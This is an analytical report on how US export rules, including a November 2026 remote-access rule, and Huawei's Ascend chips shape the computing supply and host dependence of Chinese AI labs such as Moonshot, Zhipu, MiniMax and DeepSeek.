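Sales to most Chinese companies need a US licence only for advanced chips and certain other sensitive goods, but sales to a company on the Entity List need one for almost anything covered by US export rules, and BIS usually refuses. Nvidia therefore can't freely sell Zhipu even its weaker chips. The listing didn't clearly stop Zhipu from renting, because BIS did not regard the sale of computing time as an export. This gave Zhipu another reason to rent, but it can't be the only one, since Zhipu's large hardware purchases date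 from 2022 and 2023, before the listing.

The January 2026 policy may have put Zhipu at a further disadvantage. Its screening condition covers unauthorised users, such as parties barred under part 744 of the export regulations, which includes the Entity List. If Alibaba Cloud bought H200s under a licence with that condition, it could presumably rent them to Moonshot or MiniMax but would have to keep Zhipu from using them. American officials would find that hard to check inside a Chinese data centre. A cautious cloud provider might still turn Zhipu away to protect its own chip supply, which would leave Zhipu more dependent on hosts with Chinese chips.

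### Why labs could rent abroad

BIS had long held that selling computing time is not an export. The chip stays where it is while the customer sends in data and receives results. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese lab the same chips that Nvidia could not ship to Shanghai.

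Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Alibaba could not buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company that had bought some.

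One such company was Megaspeed, which is nominally Singaporean and has close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of smuggling. Because Alibaba sometimes rents servers itself, a lab that uses Alibaba Cloud might be running on machines that belong to a foreign company, which could cut off both Alibaba and the lab.

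For about a year, sellers could not be sure that the headquarters requirement still barred them from selling to Chinese companies abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had moved the requirement into a different part of the regulations when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration left the door open to such sales for a year, and that it is unclear how many chips went through. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the requirement had been in force all along. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, so Chinese companies may still hold a sizeable stock abroad from that year.

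Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate combines illegal imports with renting that was mostly legal. The two have different effects on who controls a lab, because Chinese officials can reach a smuggled chip in Gansu more easily than a rented one in Malaysia.

### The rule of November 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the new rule appeared, over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board has since reinstated him. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Treasury Secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

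BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in the other countries in a group under US arms embargoes. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

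A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips concerned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. An operator therefore can't split one large cluster among neighbouring buildings and count each separately. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for European customers would need a licence before giving Moonshot more than the permitted amount.

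Data centres that already exceeded the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS considers applications case by case, so it could let one Chinese lab rent abroad and refuse another.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A delivery to a data centre in one of these countries may therefore need a licence even if the data centre has never had a Chinese customer.

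The licence requirement for remote access also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This helps the conglomerates more than the labs. Alibaba has a huge shopping business and ByteDance owns TikTok, so they could run recommendations on rented chips abroad and free some of their machines at home for AI models, whereas Moonshot has no comparable work to move.

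### How large the threshold is

The regulations define TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, and bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s.

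The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the two have the same score. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. The rents in the table use illustrative prices of $2 an hour for a Hopper chip and $4 for a Blackwell.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | A year's rent for that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | about $13m |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 | about $12m |

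A cluster of 20,000 H100s or H200s has a total TPP of about 317 million, 26 times the limit. To rent that many chips abroad without a licence, a lab would have to split them across at least 27 separate data centres that don't operate as a single cluster. That would make them unsuitable for a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

A site below the limit could still train a smaller model. Training V3, its December 2024 model, took DeepSeek about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, and 760 chips could do the same work in about five months. A lab could also use such a site for inference. At three eight-chip servers per copy, 760 H200s could run about thirty copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The rule therefore still allows a lab to serve customers from many small foreign sites, but a next-generation training run abroad now needs a licence.

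### Moonshot's 20,000 chips from Alibaba

The largest reported cluster is the one Moonshot rents from its shareholder Alibaba. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the agreement covers about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, according to a Reuters story by Rooprai on 31 July 2026. According to the Bloomberg report, the cluster supplies a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. Reuters could not confirm the report or reach Moonshot.

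An Alibaba spokesperson told Reuters that the alleged supply of H200s was "completely groundless". The Next Web points out that Alibaba denied only the type of chip, not the arrangement, and declined to name the chips involved. Several of Bloomberg's sources had said the agreement was specifically for H200s.

The cluster's computing power depends heavily on the type of chip. If the chips are H800s, Alibaba's denial is true and Moonshot still has the arithmetic speed of about 20,000 H100s. If they are H20s, which are also Hopper chips, the cluster is equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s. That would be enough to serve a great many users, but poorly suited to training one of the world's largest models.

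Accounts also differ on what Moonshot used the cluster for. The Next Web reports that it trained Kimi K3 on these chips. Reuters' summary links the chips to the Kimi models but not to a particular training run, while the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Blackwells for K3. These accounts could all be true, since a lab can do the first long stage of training on one cluster and later stages on another. But if the most important stage ran on Blackwells elsewhere, Alibaba had less power to stop K3 than one would assume from the figure of 20,000.

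The location of the cluster is unclear. Chinese clouds have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners and leased them to customers in China, according to The Next Web. If Alibaba did that with this cluster, the foreign owner may need a licence by February. If Alibaba owns the machines and they are in China, the November rule doesn't affect them.

Even with these doubts, the report is the best public evidence of how much computing an investor-host supplies to a leading independent lab. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 20,000 chips for a year would cost about $350 million, roughly the value of all the cloud credits that Moonshot seems to have received when Alibaba invested. At the same price, MiniMax's payments to Alibaba in the first half of 2026 would have covered at most 8,700 chips. Being cut off by Alibaba would probably hurt Moonshot much more than MiniMax. Alibaba kept supplying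 Moonshot even as Kimi overtook Alibaba's own Qwen models.

### The White House accusation and the Southeast Asian channel

In late July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips and of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Next Web notes that he offered no evidence for the distillation claim.

The Next Web also reports that a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company could get access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia. The Next Web places this access in Thailand. The person did not say whether Moonshot rented the chips, which was generally legal at the time, or bought them, which would have broken US rules. The confirmation therefore supports the claim that Moonshot used Blackwells, but not necessarily that it broke the law.

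Moonshot reportedly wanted more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relays a report from The Information, a technology news site, that K4 will be significantly larger than K3. Moonshot's demand for foreign machines was growing even though it already had a big agreement with Alibaba. The simpler explanation is that Alibaba could not legally buy Blackwells for its data centres in China, though Moonshot may have wanted to reduce its dependence on Alibaba.

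### Thirty-two servers in Qingyang

A much smaller deal is documented in more detail. According to financing documents that Bloomberg saw in November, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, Nvidia's top Blackwell product. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the rental is worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) and that the servers, made by the American company Super Micro, are in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China.

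Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, owns the servers. It borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show how the drinks company got the servers.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have been hiding a real customer, or may have used a well-known name to get a loan and removed it when reporters called. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers, and Super Micro said it does no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

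If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 chips, a little over 1% of the number in the Alibaba cluster. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the US rate, so the same rental there would cost about $14 million. Someone was apparently willing to pay $50 million more to have some of the best chips inside China. A lab could use them for experiments or to serve customers, but a handful of such deals could not replace Alibaba.

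Lingmeixin also pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for its loan. If it defaulted, the bank might be able to take the servers, even if the tenant had paid its rent on time. A lab that rents from small resellers to avoid depending on a conglomerate could lose its servers because a reseller failed to repay a loan.

### Europe and Indonesia

On 6 November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was also seeking remote access to chips held by European neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. She noted that American law did not then restrict such sales. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. Neither report describes a signed contract.

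The rule came out ten days after Hess's report. Within the week, Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $4 per chip-hour, a $150 million rental at a single site would have to be spread over almost thirteen years to stay below the new limit. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries, so the operator might not have been able to get the chips.

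This is the most informative of the Moonshot cases about the power to cut off computing. The US changed a rule, and within days Moonshot lost a planned supply of chips. The US could do this without owning the data centre or any shares in Moonshot, because the operator needed Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had to obey American law.

### What the rule means for MiniMax and Zhipu

MiniMax has bought computing power from suppliers based in Singapore. It earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to run models near its foreign users. The filings don't show whether those suppliers gave it restricted chips, or how many. But a customer of MiniMax's size could easily exceed the new limit, which is equivalent to only about $13 million a year of H100 rental at one site. A host above the limit must apply for a licence or rent less to MiniMax. If MiniMax can spread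 its foreign inference over several smaller sites, it may stay under the limit at each one.

A foreign host that can choose its customers has more reason to avoid Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List and any mistake is therefore riskier for the host. Zhipu also installs much of what it sells on clients' own machines, for which the clients have to find the chips. The new rule may therefore disrupt Zhipu's services less than MiniMax's, though this reasoning does not apply to its training.

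### Why the rule may strengthen domestic hosts

Until November, a lab that Alibaba threatened to cut off could rent machines in Southeast Asia instead. It could also hope to survive if officials told every cloud in China to turn it away, because they had no control over the foreign machines, though they could still put pressure on the lab's founders.

That alternative has become much weaker in a few weeks. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the server makers Dell and Supermicro can't fill orders from those four countries because Nvidia has blocked deliveries. Bankers who had agreed to finance the Singaporean company Aolani's data centre project for ByteDance have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research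 firm SemiAnalysis, puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

More money will not quickly solve the labs' shortage of computing. According to the description of Leong's (2026) podcast *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing to spend it on. Moonshot can raise another billion dollars and still need a domestic cloud to supply the machines. Besides a high price, that cloud could demand shares, early access to models or a commitment of several years.

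The conglomerates have lost supply too. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Alibaba therefore has fewer chips to offer Moonshot and more reason to keep them for Qwen. It might cut back a tenant's access simply because it is short of chips, but for a lab in the middle of a takeoff, the effect would be much the same as if Alibaba were trying to control it.

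The state may gain more than any single conglomerate. Officials can press Alibaba and Tencent at once, so the rivalry between the two doesn't protect a lab from them, and a lab that both companies refused would now find little large-scale capacity abroad. Huawei and the state-linked clouds should also gain customers, because they can offer chips that don't depend on an American licence. In the Korean financial newspaper report *中기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차*, 박 (2026) already expected in late November that Chinese companies would concentrate on chips developed at home.

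SemiAnalysis expects labs to train in China and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would fit how the threshold works, since labs can split inference among small sites. It would also put a new model on domestic machines during training, before its release, when a host or ministry would have the most to gain by copying it.

### Reasons to doubt this effect

Large numbers of restricted chips still reach China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is roughly 750,000 chips. Even a small part of that supply could keep several labs running.

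Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country to which it first ships the server. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. Their estimate of this trade is around $11 billion or more in 2026. The figures don't show whether the servers went to labs, conglomerates or state-linked clouds.

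Smuggling gives the domestic hosts more power if Alibaba or a telecom operator gets most of the chips. If the chips go to hundreds of companies like Lingmeixin instead, labs have more sellers to choose from, and none is important enough to give them orders. But small lots cost far more, and engineers can't easily join machines in different cities into one training cluster. Resellers may help a lab keep serving customers during a dispute with Alibaba, but they are unlikely to meet its needs during a takeoff.

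Stockpiles will also reduce the effect of US restrictions. Chips already in China keep working whatever BIS does, and the May 2026 guidance let data centres abroad go on using restricted chips they already had. But a stockpile helps whoever owns it. DeepSeek has its own clusters, which give it some independence. Moonshot rents, so the chips that protect it from US restrictions may also keep it dependent on Alibaba.

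Enforcement could be weak. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and was still asking Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. President Trump has suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid upsetting relations with China, so a future trade deal might loosen the new rule too. Data centres that already serve Chinese labs face only "future" restrictions if they continue without a licence, and a host that has all the chips it needs might take that risk. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

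So far, though, companies have complied faster than the government has required. Moonshot abandoned its Indonesian deal three months before the licence deadline, and Nvidia and the banks pulled back while cloud providers were still complaining that nobody knew how to apply. Angering Washington would hurt these companies much more than losing a Chinese tenant. If the government grants licences freely, the business could return just as fast.

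Another gap in the rules is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that chips that never leave the country are not exports. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it is not yet law. US data centres would be an odd choice for a lab trying to escape Alibaba or Beijing, because the US government could cut the lab off or try to seize its model.

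Machines in Malaysia or Europe carried a milder form of the same risk. Their owners needed American chips and had good reason to cooperate with American investigators. A lab with a secret and decisive lead would have been reckless to store its weights there, and Beijing would probably have tried to stop it. Renting abroad was therefore more useful to an ordinary growing company in a dispute with its cloud provider than to a lab in a takeoff. The loss of that option may matter mainly because it affects the terms labs must accept from domestic hosts now, before any of them has such a lead.

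## Huawei Ascend chips and the state-linked clouds that run them

If American rules push labs back to hosts inside China, much depends on whether Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's. A lab that can train on Ascend doesn't need American approval for its chip supply, but it relies on Huawei, which designs the chips, writes their software, rents them out through its own cloud and trains competing models on them.

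### What a lab has to change

AI researchers mostly write their programs in a framework called PyTorch. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes each operation to CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, which has a fast routine, or kernel, for it. Ascend chips can't run CUDA. They use Huawei's replacement, CANN, and an adapter matches PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. A standard model may need few changes to run on Ascend, but frontier labs get much of their speed from kernels their engineers wrote for Nvidia chips, and they have to rewrite those for Ascend.

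Sometimes developers also have to change the model to suit the chip. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying large blocks of numbers and another, the vector unit, for simpler steps that treat each number separately. The vector unit is relatively weak. China Telecom and Huawei altered the design of a recent model to account for this weakness, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

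To run finished models, many companies use vLLM, an open-source program that handles requests from many users at once. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators* describes Huawei's Ascend plug-in for vLLM as a separate, fast-changing body of code that replaces large parts of the program and whose working features depend on the version. A Huawei engineer described the plug-in more simply at a MiniMax event in December 2026, comparing it to a universal socket.

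The Ascend 910 series also lacks native support for FP8, the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek largely trained its V3 model. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and FP8 can represent both very small and very large values. The Ascend chips handle 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers, but integers are evenly spaced, so engineers must choose a suitable scale for each group of numbers. This is manageable for a finished model. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, converted DeepSeek's R1 to 8-bit integers and found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

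Errors do more harm in training, because a small error in one kernel affects every later step and may not show up for weeks. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes how their engineers checked individual operations and then whole training runs for agreement with other hardware. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips add FP8, which should remove part of this problem.

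A large model also has to run on many chips at once, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for each other's results. *MixServe* (2026) gives the link speeds of two small test clusters. Between servers, the Nvidia H20 cluster could move 400 gigabits a second and the Ascend 910B cluster 200. Inside a server, the Nvidia cluster could move 900 gigabytes a second and the Ascend cluster 60 (reported as 480 gigabits). Manufacturers count link speeds differently, so the real gap inside a server is probably smaller than fifteenfold, but still large.

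Breakdowns also interrupt training, because thousands of chips work in step and one faulty chip can stop them all. If each chip failed once in five years on average, to take an illustrative rate, a cluster of 8,000 would have a failure about every five and a half hours. Engineers regularly save the state of a run and restart from the last save, so the time they lose depends on how often the hardware fails and how quickly they find the fault.

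Converting from Nvidia to Ascend chips takes months of skilled work, so a lab whose Nvidia host turns hostile can't switch quickly. After the conversion, the lab can move fairly easily between hosts that have Ascend chips, because they all use Huawei's CANN software. The conversion therefore ties a lab to Huawei more than to any particular cloud.

### How Huawei makes up for weaker chips

Huawei compensates for the weakness of each chip by connecting far more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which Zuo and colleagues describe, joins 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and the other four hold only network switches. A network called Unified Bus links all the chips at nearly the same speed, whether or not they share a server. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and the extra delay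 is under a microsecond. In most clusters, chips exchange data much faster within a server than between servers.

This suits mixture-of-experts models, which many Chinese labs now use. Such a model contains hundreds of sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, a short piece of text. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back many times, and slow links would leave the chips idle.

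Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares CloudMatrix with an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
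| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

Each Ascend chip therefore does a little under a third as much arithmetic as one of the Blackwell chips, and about four-fifths as much as an H100. The large memory is useful for serving models. One CloudMatrix could hold 17 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, though that would leave little room for users' requests.

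Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue that this matters little in China, which has plenty of power but is short of advanced chips. But Huawei's design needs more than five times as many of those chips as Nvidia's to do 1.7 times the arithmetic, and each Ascend 910C contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of memory. These figures date from 2025, and both companies have newer systems.

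Huawei's engineers and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow tested the system by serving R1. Each Ascend chip read 6,688 tokens of users' prompts a second, or wrote 1,943 tokens of answers. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s averaged 4,026 and 1,850, not counting prompt text they had already processed and stored. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figures come from a controlled test, while DeepSeek's come from real traffic, which rises and falls. Still, it suggests that for inference an Ascend chip can roughly substitute for the Nvidia chips many Chinese labs were using in early 2025.

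### What developers have trained on Ascend

Huawei itself published the most detailed account of a large training run. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that the company trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Before training, Huawei's engineers simulated around 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited the hardware. They reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier.

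The paper measures efficiency by model flops utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic that goes into training the model:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Huawei began with an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Its engineers had three main problems: slow communication between chips, a shortage of memory, and experts that received uneven amounts of work. They overlapped communication with calculation, moved some data temporarily to the servers' ordinary memory, and shifted experts between chips as demand changed. These changes raised MFU to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, which together processed 1.46 million tokens a second.

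That is about 243 tokens per chip per second. DeepSeek trained V3, which is a similar size, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, or roughly 1,470 tokens per chip per second. By this rough comparison, DeepSeek got six times as much training out of each chip. At Huawei's speed, 6,000 Ascend chips would need almost four months to process V3's training data, whereas DeepSeek's roughly 2,000 H800s needed about two. The gap is partly because Huawei designed its model for the older 910B, which has one die where the 910C has two, and partly because DeepSeek used FP8. A host could make up the difference by using many more Ascend chips.

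The Ascend runs with the best public evidence are these:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Huawei | 718 billion | about 6,000 |
| TeleChat3-MoE, December 2025 | China Telecom, with Huawei | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | thousands |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | Zhipu | about 16 billion | undisclosed |
| Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | China Telecom, with Huawei | 285 billion | 8,192 |

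Chi and Xu report, citing other media, that China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. In late November, China Telecom spent three days livestreaming the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips during training. The livestream was publicity, but it suggests that the cluster wasn't breaking down repeatedly.

Huawei helped to train every large language model in the table, so its chips can train one when its engineers work on the project. It is less certain that an independent lab could do the same without Huawei's help. A lab that needs Huawei's staff to work on its training run depends on Huawei even if it owns the machines, and it has to let those staff learn a good deal about its work.

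Other companies have trained on Chinese chips whose makers they haven't named. According to Chi and Xu, Meituan, a food delivery company with its own AI team, finished training LongCat-2.0 in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has confirmed that it did the first and longest stage of training for its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The LongCat cluster is the strongest sign that training on Chinese chips now works at a very large scale, though its chips may not be Ascend.

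### Which Zhipu models Ascend trained

Zhipu has more reason than its rivals to use Ascend, because it is on the US Entity List. The clearest case is its image generator, GLM-Image. Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained it entirely on Ascend, using MindSpore. *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Zhipu did not disclose how many chips it used or how much computation the training took, so outsiders can't judge how efficient the training was. GLM-Image is also far smaller than a leading language model, with about 16 billion parameters.

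Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), says engineers adapted GLM-5, the company's flagship language model of February 2026, to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, Cambricon and Moore Threads, "from underlying kernels to upper-level inference frameworks". That describes running the model, and doesn't establish where Zhipu trained it. Many people believe that Zhipu also trained GLM-5 wholly on Ascend. *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats this and credits Reuters.

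The report contains mixed evidence about which chips Zhipu used. In the stage of training where the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, Zhipu generated the attempts in FP8. The Ascend 910 series doesn't support FP8 natively, so at least this work may have run on Nvidia chips. But Zhipu also changed part of DeepSeek's design because DeepSeek had tuned it for Nvidia's H800, which made it unsuitable for other hardware.

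Zhipu could feasibly have trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips. It trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, about as many as Huawei's Pangu. At Pangu's training speed, 10,000 Ascend chips could have processed that much text in about four and a half months. The most the evidence supports is that Zhipu has trained one modest model fully on Ascend and may have trained GLM-5 on it in whole or in part.

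Zhipu's plans are much larger. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) relays a July Bloomberg report that the company has finished building a site to train its frontier models and switched on part of it. Zhipu also operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. It may be returning to running its own machines after years of moving towards cloud providers.

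The gigawatt figure describes the site's size and probably not the number of chips running there. At CloudMatrix's power use, a full gigawatt would run nearly 690,000 Ascend chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. Zhipu's revenue is far too small to pay for that many, so others must have paid for most of whatever is installed. Whatever the site is called, Zhipu still has a host if a state company or a city owns the building or the chips.

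### DeepSeek's failed run and what came after

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the problems delayed the model. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software.

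The report that DeepSeek couldn't make Ascend work in early 2025, even with Huawei's help, relied on unnamed sources. If the report is right, a lab with weaker engineers would probably have failed too, because DeepSeek has some of China's best low-level programmers. Huawei published its Pangu results in the same period. The two accounts can both be true, because Huawei chose a model to suit its chips, which DeepSeek presumably didn't want to do.

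Since then DeepSeek has invested heavily in running its models on Ascend. On 1 December 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Huawei's chips. Chi and Xu report that in live operation, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds. Such a short delay suggests the system had already processed and stored most of each input. One Ascend chip earned about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices, so DeepSeek could apparently make money on Ascend even at a high rent.

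Others have trained DeepSeek's models further on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 family on a large Ascend system. Post-training starts from a finished model and takes much less computing than building one, but "full-parameter" post-training adjusts all the weights, so the hardware has to handle the whole model. None of this shows that DeepSeek has trained a flagship model from scratch on Ascend. If DeepSeek later did so, that would be much stronger evidence for Ascend than another Pangu model, because DeepSeek has already tried and abandoned the attempt.

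### Serving finished models on Chinese chips

When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, both Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Ascend supported the model immediately, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support* (2026). Alibaba designs its own chip, Zhenwu. Support at release means engineers had prepared the software to run the finished model. It doesn't show which chips were used to train it, and the press reports on Moonshot's own computing all concern Nvidia chips.

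*Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn, reports Zhipu's statement that its GLM-5.3-Flash model runs entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips. Before the official launch in August, Zhipu released the model anonymously to developers as Ox Alpha, and they used more than 60 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) confirms that Chinese chips handled all of that traffic. Earlier the same month, TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) had reported that Zhipu was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

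The 100,000 chips are five times the number in Moonshot's reported Nvidia cluster, though many are probably much weaker. Neither account names the chipmakers or specifies how many of the chips Zhipu owns.

MiniMax has also adapted M4, the flagship model it released in December 2026, for Chinese chips. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, a limit that lab founders rarely admit in public. His engineers had redesigned the system to do less arithmetic and to use solid-state drives in the calculations, which he said made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier.

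Inference on Chinese chips may matter more for a takeoff lead than for ordinary business, because the leading lab would need to run so many copies of its model. It could train the model on Nvidia chips at Alibaba and then run the copies on Ascend chips elsewhere, which would give it a second source of computing if Alibaba cut it off. But this would also put the weights in a second company's data centres, perhaps those of a state operator, making them easier for others to access.

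### How many Ascend chips there are

Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it makes, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would fill about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems and do as much arithmetic as about 190,000 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack. By comparison, SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that roughly 750,000 restricted foreign chips have reached China, though that total includes older models and built up over several years. Ascend adds a lot to China's supply but does not yet replace Nvidia.

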